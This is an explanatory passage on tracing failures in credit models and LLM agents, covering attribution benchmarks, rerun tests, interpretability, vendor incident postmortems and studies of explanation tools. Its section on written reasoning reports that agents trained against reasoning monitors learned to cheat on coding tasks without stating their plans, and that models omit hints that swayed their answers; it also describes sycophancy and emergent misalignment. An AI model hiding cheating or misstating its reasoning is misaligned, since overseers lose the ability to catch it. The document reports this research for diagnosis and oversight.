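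The engineer can make a rough estimate herself by combining a replay with a simple causal model. Suppose 1,000 people apply each day, and replaying a sample with the correct debts shows that the fault causes 250 extra approvals a day. Those applicants' corrected scores average 0.40, so about 150 of them will default. If the bank loses €5,000 on each default and earns €500 on each repaid loan, the fault costs it €750,000 − €50,000 = €700,000 a day, or €1.4 million from Tuesday morning to Thursday morning.

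Each of these numbers could be wrong. But even at a tenth of the estimate, waiting would cost €140,000, far more than a few days of overtime for the underwriters who check the held loans. She can hold the loans now and improve the estimate later.

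## How are failures of language models and agents explained?

The engineer could trace the jump in approvals to one field because the credit model reads the same fields for every applicant. Suppose the bank also runs an assistant, an agent that answers customers' messages and can make changes to their accounts. A message has no debts column, so nobody can count how often debts are missing. Software can score how much each word of a message contributed to the answer, but the words differ from message to message, so there is little to compare between a control window and an incident window.

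An agent works in many steps, and the output of each step becomes part of the input to the next. After one early mistake, every later step may therefore look sensible given its input. Language models also usually generate text partly at random, so the same request can fail once and succeed when repeated.

Here is an invented trace from the bank's assistant.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A customer asks for a refund of the €90 fee she paid for repaying her loan early |
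| 2 | The model decides to check the bank's policy and searches for "early repayment fee refund" |
| 3 | The search tool returns the policy from 2023, which allows refunds within 30 days. The current policy, which allows none, comes second in the ranking, and the tool passes on only the top result |
| 4 | The model looks up the customer's account and finds that she paid the fee 12 days ago |
| 5 | The model reasons that 12 days is less than 30, so she qualifies |
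| 6 | The model instructs the payment tool to refund €90 |
| 7 | The payment tool confirms the refund |
| 8 | The model tells the customer that her money is on its way |

An auditor notices the refund three weeks later. The logs contain no errors, the payment tool did what the model instructed, and the reasoning in step 5 is correct if the 2023 policy applies. The error began in step 3, when the search returned that outdated policy. A more capable model might make the same mistake because it would receive the same document. The fix is to remove the old policy from the search index.

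*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) points out that an agent usually decides on a harmful action in an earlier step than the one that carries it out. Failures can also be easy to miss. In the tests of *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for evaluating multi-agent systems, about 75% of failures were plausible-looking but unusable answers that triggered no error signal.

Checking only the final answer therefore isn't enough. Naveed and colleagues point out that it can miss loops, unnecessary tool calls and unsafe actions that led to a correct answer. When a system looks up documents before it answers, they recommend assessing the retrieval and the answer separately. At the bank, assessing the retrieval would show that the search hadn't returned the policy now in force, and assessing the answer would show that it followed from the document the model received.

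### Finding the agent and the step

Many systems divide the work among several agents, with one searching the web, for example, and another doing calculations. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, asked whether a language model could read the record of a failed run and name the agent and the step responsible. They first had to define responsibility. A mistake by agent *i* at step *t* is a decisive error if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow from the correction, would turn the failure into a success. If there are several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause:

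$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)\,:\,\Delta_{i,t}=1} t$$

Here $\Delta_{i,t}$ equals 1 if the mistake is decisive and 0 otherwise. In the bank's trace, the model could have prevented the refund at step 5, by noticing the policy's date, or at step 6, by asking a colleague to approve the payment. Step 3 is the answer because it comes before both.

The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. All but one of these systems are small teams of agents, each assembled by software for a single question. The exception is Magentic-One, a general-purpose system designed by hand, whose runs can exceed 100 steps. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the failures. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

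The researchers then tested GPT-4o in several ways. It named the right agent most often, 53.5% of the time, when it read the whole record at once. It named the right step most often, but still only 14.2% of the time, when it read the record one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw. Random guessing would have averaged about 21% for agents and 12% for steps. On the longest records, accuracy at naming the step fell to almost zero.

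Those averages include tests in which GPT-4o was given the correct answer to the original question. Without that answer, step-by-step reading found the right step in 15% of runs by generated teams and 9% of runs by Magentic-One. The tests without the answer better match an operator's situation, since operators seldom have the correct answers to customers' questions.

The method was more useful for analysing many failures together. When Zhang and colleagues added up the verdicts on all the Magentic-One runs, every way of reading the records correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. A team with 60 failed runs might therefore learn which agent to work on first, even if many individual diagnoses are wrong.

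### Better results in 2026

Newer methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model map how information moved through the run before it assigns blame. The software links each tool request to its result, and each calculation or conclusion to the earlier steps it used. The model then lists suspicious steps, traces each one back to its sources and forward to its effects, and judges which correction would have prevented the failure.

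In one example, a system of agents has to count the films that two top-ten rankings have in common. At step 12, an agent retrieves a table of one ranking from the web, which lists *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent compares the rankings but leaves out *Demon Slayer* and uses the film in eleventh place instead. At step 19, the system answers five, when the correct number is six. DeFA attributes the error to step 16, as the human experts did. The bank's assistant, by contrast, correctly read a document that it should never have received.

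In Deng and colleagues' tests on Who&When, DeFA identified the right agent 72.3% of the time and the right step 52.7% of the time, more often than any of the seven other methods. The same underlying model, GLM-5.2, found the right step only 17.9% of the time when it simply read the whole record, so most of the improvement comes from DeFA's procedure.

Other work suggests that a better model is not enough. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) tested models of several sizes on Who&When and found that larger ones were not clearly better at naming the faulty step. In *FALAT* (2026), which also follows dependencies between steps, the strongest model working alone found the step in 38.8% of runs by generated teams and 18.9% of runs by the hand-built system. The full method raised these figures to 46.0% and 29.1%. Counting answers up to five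 steps away raised the figure for the hand-built system to as much as 53.4%. An answer that close might still save an engineer a lot of reading in a run of 100 steps.

DeFA scores higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. On 300 of its text-based runs, DeFA found the right step 80.3% of the time. Of these runs, 89 had several agents to choose from, and DeFA named the right one in 85.4% of them. Each failure in Who&When Pro was made by inserting one error into a run. A real failure may have several contributing mistakes or none that stands out, so these scores probably overstate what an operator can expect.

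DeFA usually located the error but was much worse at naming its type, such as an invented fact or a wrong tool setting. It named the type correctly in 41.0% of the runs. Its diagnoses are therefore less reliable for an operator who wants to classify an incident than for one who wants to find where the error occurred.

### How reliable are the labels?

Part of the difficulty lies in the correct answers that experts supplied. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the failures in Who&When and found the expert's label uncertain in 14. In nine of those 14, the system had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents shared the blame. For example, one told another to click on a control that didn't exist, and the second clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers could see no clear error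 at the step the experts had chosen. (Some cases had more than one of these problems.)

GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. A low score can therefore mean that the model is bad at diagnosis or that the question has no single answer. The bank's trace is also ambiguous, since someone could argue that the first mistake was in step 2, where the model should have searched for the current policy.

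A high score can also mislead. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that a program that always picks the last step as the cause is right 67% to 96% of the time on existing test sets. The same program does little better than chance on failures where a rerun can confirm the decisive step. In the bank's trace, it would pick the polite message to the customer.

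### Types of agent failure

The best-known taxonomy of failures in systems of agents is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from 2025. It is based on a study of seven popular frameworks for building such systems, in which six people annotated results from more than 200 tasks. MAST divides 14 kinds of failure into three groups: faults in how the system or task is specified, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the result.

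The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. If two people would agree 20% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed about 90% of the time. The creators kept revising the definitions between rounds of labelling, so people who have only read the definitions may agree less.

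Consistent labels are useful for counting failures and sending them to the right team, but they don't establish a cause. An annotator could fairly label the bank assistant's error a verification failure, since it didn't check the date on the policy. But *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) notes that MAST's creators report frequent verification failures even in successful runs. The assistant may skip this check every day without doing harm when the search returns the right policy. The paper argues that reading a finished transcript isn't enough to tell whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it.

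Language models that assign failure labels also disagree with one another. *MAESTRO* gave three models the same final responses and correct answers, and they still differed on the details of what had gone wrong.

A team can make a reasonable start on its own failure taxonomy with few examples. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into six broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 specific kinds. A random sample of 50 runs contained all the broad and narrower categories and, on average, 81% of the specific kinds. Finding 99% of the specific kinds took 2,000 runs. Rare kinds included agents giving in to each other too easily and misreading a tool's output.

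### Changing the suspected step

A step in a failed run is a decisive error if correcting it and rerunning the later steps would make the system succeed. Many diagnostic tools only ask a language model to predict whether it would, but an engineer can often test this directly.

At the bank, she would first connect the assistant to a dummy payment tool, so that no test pays the customer another €90. She would then restore the assistant to its state just before step 3, replace the 2023 policy with the current one and let it continue. Suppose she runs this ten times and the assistant correctly refuses the refund in nine. She should also run it ten times with the 2023 policy still in place before concluding that the 2023 policy caused the refund. If the assistant refuses only once in those runs, changing the policy raised the success rate by 80 percentage points. If it refuses eight times, the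 refund was mostly chance and changing the policy makes little difference.

*CausalFlow* (2026) applies the idea automatically. For each step, a language model proposes several small corrections, and the software reruns everything after the step with each one. A step counts as responsible if at least one correction turns the failure into a success. A rule like this can wrongly mark a step as responsible, because some runs succeed on a second attempt anyway. In one dataset that Canale and Soulis cite, simply rerunning a failed task fixed it 6.9% of the time. If ten corrections had no effect and each rerun had that same chance of success, at least one would succeed about half the time.

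Ma and colleagues built a more complete system called DoVer, short for "do, then verify". It divides a failed run into separate attempts wherever the agents made a new plan. For each attempt, a language model suggests which step went wrong and writes a correction, such as a clearer instruction to another agent or a revised plan. DoVer keeps everything before that step, makes the change and lets the agents continue. If the agents carry out the correction faithfully and the task still fails, the suggested cause is probably wrong.

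DoVer turned 18% of Magentic-One's failures into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. It recovered 49% of a different agent framework's failures on a set of mathematics problems. Depending on the tasks, it confirmed or ruled out between 30% and 60% of the suggested causes and left the rest undecided. DoVer changes only plans and messages, so it can't give an agent a missing ability, such as searching within a web page, even if the diagnosis is right.

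### Testing the diagnosis against a placebo

Canale and Soulis used reruns to compare how well different language models diagnose failures. They built a simulated online shop in which agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct the stock records. The simulation is deterministic, so the software can restore any earlier state exactly. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action *a′* at one step *t*. Its score is the difference between two success rates:

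$$\text{score} = \frac{s(t,a')}{5} - \frac{s(t,a_t)}{5}$$

Here *s* is the number of successes in five reruns from step *t*. The first term uses the proposed action. The second is a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action $a_t$ and then continues. Subtracting the placebo term removes the successes that would have happened without the diagnosis.

The test used 62 failures with an average of 66 steps. It included only failures that recurred, so the placebo seldom succeeded. The best of 13 recent models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. No difference between any two models was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons, so the test doesn't show which model an operator should choose. There were five failures that no model could repair. Making one strong model intervene only at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points,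 so choosing the last step, which works on labelled test sets, doesn't work here.

A model that explains failures well can still be poor at preventing them. In another test from the same study, five models watched runs as they unfolded and could replace one action before it became irreversible. GPT-6.1 Sol, among the best at explaining failures afterwards, was the worst of the five at preventing them. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 points lower when supervising live than when diagnosing failures afterwards. A bank whose assistant writes good incident reports would therefore need to test it separately before letting it block refunds.

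### Limits of rerunning

Canale and Soulis point out that a correction can succeed at a step later than the earliest cause. If the engineer replaced step 6 with a request for human approval, the refund would not happen, but the search tool would still return the 2023 policy for the next customer. She should keep testing earlier steps until a correction no longer helps. The earliest correction that works is the best guide to the repair, while a later one may be a good mitigation.

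Sometimes two steps cause a failure together. This would happen if the assistant paid out only when it had the old policy and also skipped its usual date check. Shah divides the credit with Shapley values, this time with the steps as the players. In a test on an artificial system, two interacting steps received 0.44 and 0.45, for a total very close to the correct value of 0.91, and an irrelevant step received almost nothing. This shows that the calculation works when the cause is known in advance, but Shah validated it only on artificial systems.

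In production, restoring an earlier state can be the hardest part of a rerun. Websites change, another customer may have altered the same account, and nobody can unsend an email. Even when a full rerun is possible, *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes it as expensive and hard to interpret, because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the correction. The paper instead proposes replaying a single decision with different information. The bank's engineer could give the model everything it had at step 5, but replace the old policy with the current one, and see whether it still decides to pay. This is cheap and doesn't touch any accounts, but it can't show what would have happened afterwards.

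To run any of these tests, the bank has to save the conversation, each document the search returned, each tool's input and output, and the versions of the model and its instructions. Without the text of the 2023 policy in the trace, the engineer would see only that the assistant had looked up "the policy" and followed it.

### Looking inside a model

Another way to diagnose a failure is to examine the numbers that a language model computes while it processes text. These numbers, called hidden states, contain information about each word and its context, but no single number has an obvious meaning.

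In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use hidden states to find the faulty step in a run. They pass the record of the run through an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, and average its hidden states over each step. They select the layers that best distinguish faulty steps from others, and calculate how far each step departs from the average step in successful runs. A smaller network, trained on about 1,500 failed and 1,000 successful runs, then scores each step.

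ReCast ranked the right step first in 45.4% of the Who&When runs by generated teams and 33.3% of those by Magentic-One. On Who&When Pro, where Jin and colleagues could train it on other examples from the same benchmark, it reached 91.4%. A company with thousands of labelled failures of its own system might get similar results, but most companies will not have that many.

The hidden states come from the model that reads the record. The agents that failed may have used a different model, so ReCast doesn't reveal what happened inside them. It also returns only a score for each step, so someone still has to read the step and work out what is wrong with it.

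OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines the internals of models that became generally harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or incorrect advice. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's hidden states as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can often guess what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

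The researchers compared the model's features before and after the harmful training. One feature that stood out was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. To test whether it caused the harmful behavior, they changed the model's hidden states directly. Strengthening the feature made a normal model give harmful answers, and weakening it made the harmful model behave better. This test follows the same logic as changing a step and rerunning, and it gives much stronger evidence than the label alone, which depends on somebody's reading of the examples.

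In a later study from December 2025, OpenAI compared bad and acceptable answers from a single model to find the features that contributed most to the difference. This would suit incidents where there is no earlier version without the problem to compare with. But in the experiment with the toxic persona feature, researchers had deliberately trained the models to misbehave and knew which training data caused it, so the experiment doesn't show how often the method would find an unknown cause in a system that customers are using.

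The method also requires access to the hidden states, so the bank can't use sparse autoencoders if it rents its language model from a supplier and receives only text. They would also be the wrong place to start for the mistaken refund, because the model was working properly with an outdated document.

### How two developers explained their incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic do have access to the insides of their models, and each published an account of a production incident in 2025.

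OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April of that year, and users soon noticed that the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, explains that the usual tests and a trial with a small group of users had given good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

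In an early assessment of what had changed, OpenAI identified several likely contributors, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may reward answers that people enjoy over answers that are good for them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main training signal that limited sycophancy. Going back to the previous version removed the problem, which is good evidence that the update caused it but doesn't show which part of the update was responsible. To find out, OpenAI would have had to train versions of the model with each change left out.

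Anthropic's incident had a different kind of cause. In August and early September 2025, users complained that its Claude models were giving worse answers. The company's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, traces the complaints to three overlapping faults in the software and machines that ran the models:

- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic.
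- A wrong setting on some servers occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions.
- A change to the way the software selected the next word exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular type of chip. The software sometimes discarded the most likely word.

The reports looked inconsistent because the faults had different symptoms and affected different machines at different rates. Anthropic's regular tests missed the decline, partly because the models often recovered from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The engineers found the causes by examining user reports, recent changes and differences between machines, and they identified the compiler fault with a short program that reproduced it. That program gives the compiler diagnosis much stronger support than OpenAI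 had for its theory about ratings.

Neither account mentions sparse autoencoders or any other analysis of a model's internals. That makes sense in Anthropic's case, because the models had not changed. Running the same request on two types of server is a more direct test, similar to the bank engineer's replay on a clean machine. In the sycophancy case, internal features might have helped identify the change in behaviour before release, but finding its cause still required a record of the training changes. Both companies first learned from their users how serious the problem was.

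### Does the model's written reasoning show the cause?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or use a tool. In step 5 of the bank's trace, the model wrote that the policy allows 30 days and only 12 have passed, which reads like an explanation of the refund. This may not be the actual cause, though it is easy to accept as one because it is in plain language and the model wrote it at the time.

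An agent's written reasoning can reveal misbehavior that is hard to detect from its actions alone. In OpenAI's March 2025 study *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, a language model that monitored an agent on programming tasks caught far more cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the actions, because the agent often wrote down its plan to cheat. But when the researchers trained the agent to avoid such thoughts, it learned to cheat without stating its plan. A developer who uses a model's reasoning as evidence therefore has a reason not to train the model to make that reasoning look better.

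A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions and selected the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now well behind the leading ones, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. The method is still useful because it compares a model's written reasoning with an influence that the researchers planted.

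The bank can do the same. The reasoning in step 5 cites the 30-day rule, so the engineer can trace it to the 2023 policy in a few seconds. To test whether the rule determined the decision, she can change it to ten days and rerun the step. If the model now refuses the refund, the rule mattered. If the model still grants it, something else is causing the decision, perhaps an instruction to keep customers happy, and replacing the policy document won't be enough.

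## Do explanations help people find faults faster or more correctly?

The engineer could check the assistant's reasoning in a few minutes because the assistant named a rule she could change. Explanations may be less useful in other incidents. An explanation method may rank the broken debts field first, but the engineer may misread the ranking. Even if she reads it correctly, a count of missing values might have led her to the same field just as quickly.

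Researchers can test whether a method identifies a planted fault, whether a person using the method identifies it, or whether real incidents end sooner and do less harm. Meta's recall of 68% measures the method alone. Several experiments from 2020 to 2023 tested people, but they used predictive models for tabular data and images, so they provide little evidence about language models and agents.

### What data scientists overlooked

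In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) asked six data scientists at a large technology company what usually goes wrong in their work. The researchers then built six of these problems into a task based on US census data, in which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Eleven other data scientists explored the model with one of two explanation tools. One tool draws a curve for each feature of a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up the separate effects of its features. The other, SHAP, computes scores based on Shapley values.

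| Problem | How the researchers built it in | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values filled in badly | Set age to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work now | 10 |
| Duplicate categories | Used three names for federal employees | 1 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, in different forms | 3 |
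| Arbitrary categories | Sorted weekly working hours into four wide bands | 3 |
| Too few examples | Asked for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 |

The age problem resembles the bank's empty debts field, because in both cases a plausible number stood in for a missing one. It produced a visible spike in the predictions at age 38. The researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or wish to test further, but only four participants showed any. One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at an average of 5.6 out of 7.

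Everyone in this experiment had a tool, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better or worse without one. A follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience tested how much the content of an explanation matters. About half saw the real charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important.

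The false charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but did not significantly change how ready they thought it was for deployment or how many of them mentioned a suspicion. Across both groups, only 18.3% gave the model a low rating for deployment. Kaur and colleagues also found that people who used the GAM charts read them more accurately than people who used SHAP read theirs, so which tool a team chooses may matter as much as whether it has one.

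### Knowing what to look for

A model can make correct predictions for bad reasons. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) describes a model trained to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird had a sky behind it and every dog a bamboo forest. The model learned the backgrounds so well that it gave the matching animal's label to 97% of pictures showing only sky or only bamboo.

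Attribution maps, which show the parts of a picture that influenced a prediction, correctly highlighted the background when a model relied on it, but they did worse on other faults. When the researchers gave some training pictures the wrong label, the maps for those pictures looked much the same as those from a correctly trained model. Some methods also produced almost the same map after the researchers replaced the weights in a network's upper layers with random numbers.

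The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Each person saw photographs, predictions and attribution maps, and rated whether they would recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Depending on the attribution method, the median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model, 2 or 3 for one that relied on backgrounds, and 1 or 2 for one trained with wrong labels.

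The testers rejected most of the faulty models, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They were less sure about the model that relied on backgrounds. Most said that its maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some still recommended the model. A bank's engineer can't judge a model by its predictions in this way, because nobody can tell from a loan application whether the customer will repay.

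In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a larger experiment that added a group without explanations. They studied models that rely on a spurious signal, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, that is unrelated to the right answer. To confirm that a model was faulty, they added the signal to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the class linked with the signal, and as sound if less than 10% did.

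The study recruited 200 people and warned some of them about possible spurious signals. Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds: attribution maps from SmoothGrad; TCAV scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a user-chosen concept, such as stripes; or influence functions, which rank the training examples by their effect on a prediction. The table gives the median ratings on the same scale of 1 to 5.

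| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People clearly rejected the faulty model only if they had both a warning and TCAV. The researchers conclude that none of the methods is effective when the user doesn't know what signal to look for. This is a little harsh on SmoothGrad and TCAV, because even without a warning, both lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the sound model's at 4. That difference might be enough to make someone investigate further. Influence functions lowered both models' ratings equally, so they seem to have made people more cautious in general.

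Attribution maps could also raise false alarms. They often highlighted a spurious signal in the picture even when the model was not using it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a way to measure and compare how well different explanation methods do this. But a measurable difference between the explanations for a sound model and a faulty one helps operators only if they notice it and know what it means.

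A bank can give its engineers a warning similar to the one in this experiment by listing past faults, such as empty fields, currency errors and changed thresholds, in its alerts. The engineers then know what to check before they look at a chart.

### Testing a guess on new cases

Some faults, like the missing maternity pay, affect only one group, and an engineer may not think to check that group. Slice discovery algorithms search for such groups automatically. They take examples with known outcomes and find clusters of similar examples with many errors. A person then has to work out what the examples in each cluster have in common.

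Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people can tell where a model does badly, using one that detects objects such as trains and broccoli in photographs. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 sets of 20 pictures and, for each set, described a kind of picture they thought the model did badly on. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, chose some of the sets, and the rest were random selections of the model's errors.

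The researchers then looked for other pictures that fitted each description. They counted a guess as correct if the model's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that object overall. They found enough pictures to check 136 of the 180 guesses.

| How the pictures were chosen | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

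Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. The Domino result is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a tool can help people find where a model fails. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the guesses were wrong, and people had no easy way to tell which. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all guesses based on the two algorithms.

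This can happen because the algorithms search for errors. Suppose the bank's model is wrong about 15% of teachers, the same as for everyone else. An algorithm might still collect 20 teachers of whom 18 received wrong decisions. An engineer would conclude that the model fails on teachers, although a random sample of teachers would show nothing unusual. She should check a conclusion like this on cases the algorithm did not select.

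Three students saw each set, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the sets chosen by the algorithms. For 30% of the sets, all three descriptions differed. Johnson and colleagues suggest that teams could use these differences by discussing several guesses, which would work best if the teams then tested each one.

### Explanations that change or disagree

Engineers may also get a different explanation each time they retrain a model. Lyu, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Towards a Consistent Interpretation of AIOps Models*, using models that predict failures in cloud computing. (AIOps is the use of machine learning to run IT systems.) In their example, a model links the failure of a nightly job to a competing job from another team. An engineer arranges to move the competing job, but before the move, the company retrains the model on new data and the competing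 job no longer seems important.

The researchers used records of failed jobs on Google's computers and failed hard drives at Backblaze, a storage company. They compared rankings of features in three situations and found ways to make them more consistent:

- When a team trains the same model again on the same data, the ranking can change because of randomness in the learning algorithm, the search for good settings and the sampling of data. Sampling had the largest effect. Controlling all three sources made the rankings consistent.
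- When a team trains different models that perform about equally well, their rankings agree more if the models are good. Models with an AUC of at least 0.75 agreed strongly.
- When a team updates a model over time, training on the full history or on a sliding window of past data gave rankings that best matched the trends in the whole dataset.

A consistent ranking can still be wrong. If the team fixes the random numbers used in training, it will get the same ranking every time, including any errors. Consistency over time can also be a disadvantage during an incident, because a model trained on years of data may be slow to reflect a change that happened yesterday. Lyu and colleagues' advice therefore suits long-term decisions, such as rescheduling jobs, better than urgent diagnosis.

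Explanations can also differ when the model and the data stay the same, because methods measure different things. Suppose an applicant owes €30,000, and the bank's model lowers the score as debts rise to €20,000 but no further after that. A method that measures the effect of small changes will give her debts an importance of zero, since owing €100 more or less doesn't change her score. Feature ablation, which replaces her debts with zero, might raise her score by 0.30 and put debts at the top of the list. Both results are correct, but only ablation is useful for finding a false zero.

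Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that people can misuse this variety. They describe a lender that tells an applicant how much more she would have to earn to get a loan, but hides that the model would also have accepted her if she were a man. During an incident, a team could similarly choose the chart that makes its own data feed appear not to be at fault. Approximate Shapley values can also change from one run to the next because the software samples at random.

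The paper is an argument with examples, so it doesn't show how often such problems occur. It does suggest simple precautions. The bank can choose its method and baseline before an incident, repeat the calculation with several sets of random numbers, and ignore features whose rank varies widely between runs. If two methods still disagree, the engineer can correct the suspected data and rerun the model.

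Martens and colleagues also distinguish the reason a system refused someone credit from the reason that person is a bad risk. An explanation of the model gives only the first reason.

### Is a short list of suspects enough?

One could argue that these experiments set too high a standard for explanations. Meta's ranking gives an expert 30 features to investigate, and she doesn't need to believe that any particular one is broken. If she checks a feature that turns out to be fine, she loses only the time the check took.

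Explanations can save a lot of time. Suppose a company has 300 data feeds, one of them is broken, and checking a feed takes five minutes. An engineer who checks them in random order needs about 150 checks on average, or 12.5 hours. Now suppose an explanation method gives her a list of ten suspects that includes the broken feed 70% of the time. If the feed is on the list, she finds it after about 28 minutes on average. If it isn't, she has to check the other feeds too. The overall average falls to about 50 checks, or 4.2 hours.

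But few engineers would check the feeds at random. If the broken feed is empty, software that counts missing values will find it within minutes, so the list saves almost no time. If the cause is instead a changed approval threshold, every feed is intact and the engineer loses 50 minutes working through the list. That delay would cost about €24,000 at the bank's estimated loss of €700,000 a day, unless she had already stopped the extra approvals.

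The reply also depends on her actually checking. Several data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues saw something odd in a chart and found a reason to accept it. An engineer under pressure might likewise find a reason to accept the first name on her list. The language models tested by Riddell and colleagues showed a similar problem, often settling on one hypothesis too early. The argument is strongest where checks are quick and give a clear answer, and where the team's procedure requires a check before any repair.

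### What happens in live operation

Experiments can't show whether explanations help a company end its incidents sooner. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources present a monitoring approach or tool.

| Evaluation reported | Sources | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 45 | 58% |
| Offline or controlled evaluation | 24 | 31% |
| Evaluation in live production | 9 | 12% |

These figures cover monitoring of every kind, and few of the sources use feature attribution to find causes. A live evaluation might test whether an alarm detects changed data promptly, but not whether anyone understood the alert. So at most nine of these sources formally evaluate explanations in production, and the true number may be much lower.

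The figures are also a poor guide to research on explanations as a whole. The review left out approaches with no evidence of real-world deployment or of development or use by practitioners, even if researchers had tested them carefully on benchmarks, so it would have excluded many explanation methods. A tool may also work well even if the source describing it has no formal evaluation, since a company can improve its products without publishing the results.

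### A trial that could settle the matter

A convincing trial would compare on-call engineers' results on similar incidents with and without explanations. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) notes that current evaluations might not transfer to real-world scenarios and proposes a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models. A bank could build something similar by planting faults in a copy of its own system.

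The incidents should include empty fields, currency errors, faulty releases, changed thresholds and concept drift. Some should be harmless, such as a successful marketing campaign, because an explanation that makes engineers intervene every time would otherwise look good. Each engineer would handle several incidents, and chance would decide which ones came with which of these sets of tools:

- the usual logs, counts of missing values and records of recent changes
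- the same tools and a real explanation
- the same tools and an explanation taken from a different incident.

The false explanation serves as a placebo. If engineers do as well with it as with the real one, any benefit probably comes from being prompted to look more carefully. If they do much worse with it than with the usual tools alone, they trust explanations too readily.

The researchers would measure whether the engineer named the correct cause, how long she took to limit the harm, and how many wrong actions she took. They should report these separately, because she may find the cause and then choose a bad remedy. They should weight each wrong action by the damage it would do. They must also keep engineers who run out of time in the results, or a tool that fails on hard incidents will seem fast.

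To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial that compares two sets of tools needs roughly

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

attempts with each set, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of correct diagnoses. If explanations raised the share from 50% to 70%, *n* would be about 90. With three sets of tools, 45 engineers could provide this by handling six incidents each. If the improvement were only from 50% to 60%, the trial would need about 384 attempts per set. The formula treats every attempt as independent, so researchers should adjust the number for differences between engineers and between incidents.

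A company with hundreds of incidents a year could then repeat the comparison in live operation by attaching explanations to a random half of its alerts. Engineers should be able to request an explanation for any serious incident, but the analysis must count that incident in its original group. Otherwise, the hardest cases would collect in the group with explanations and make explanations look less useful than they are.
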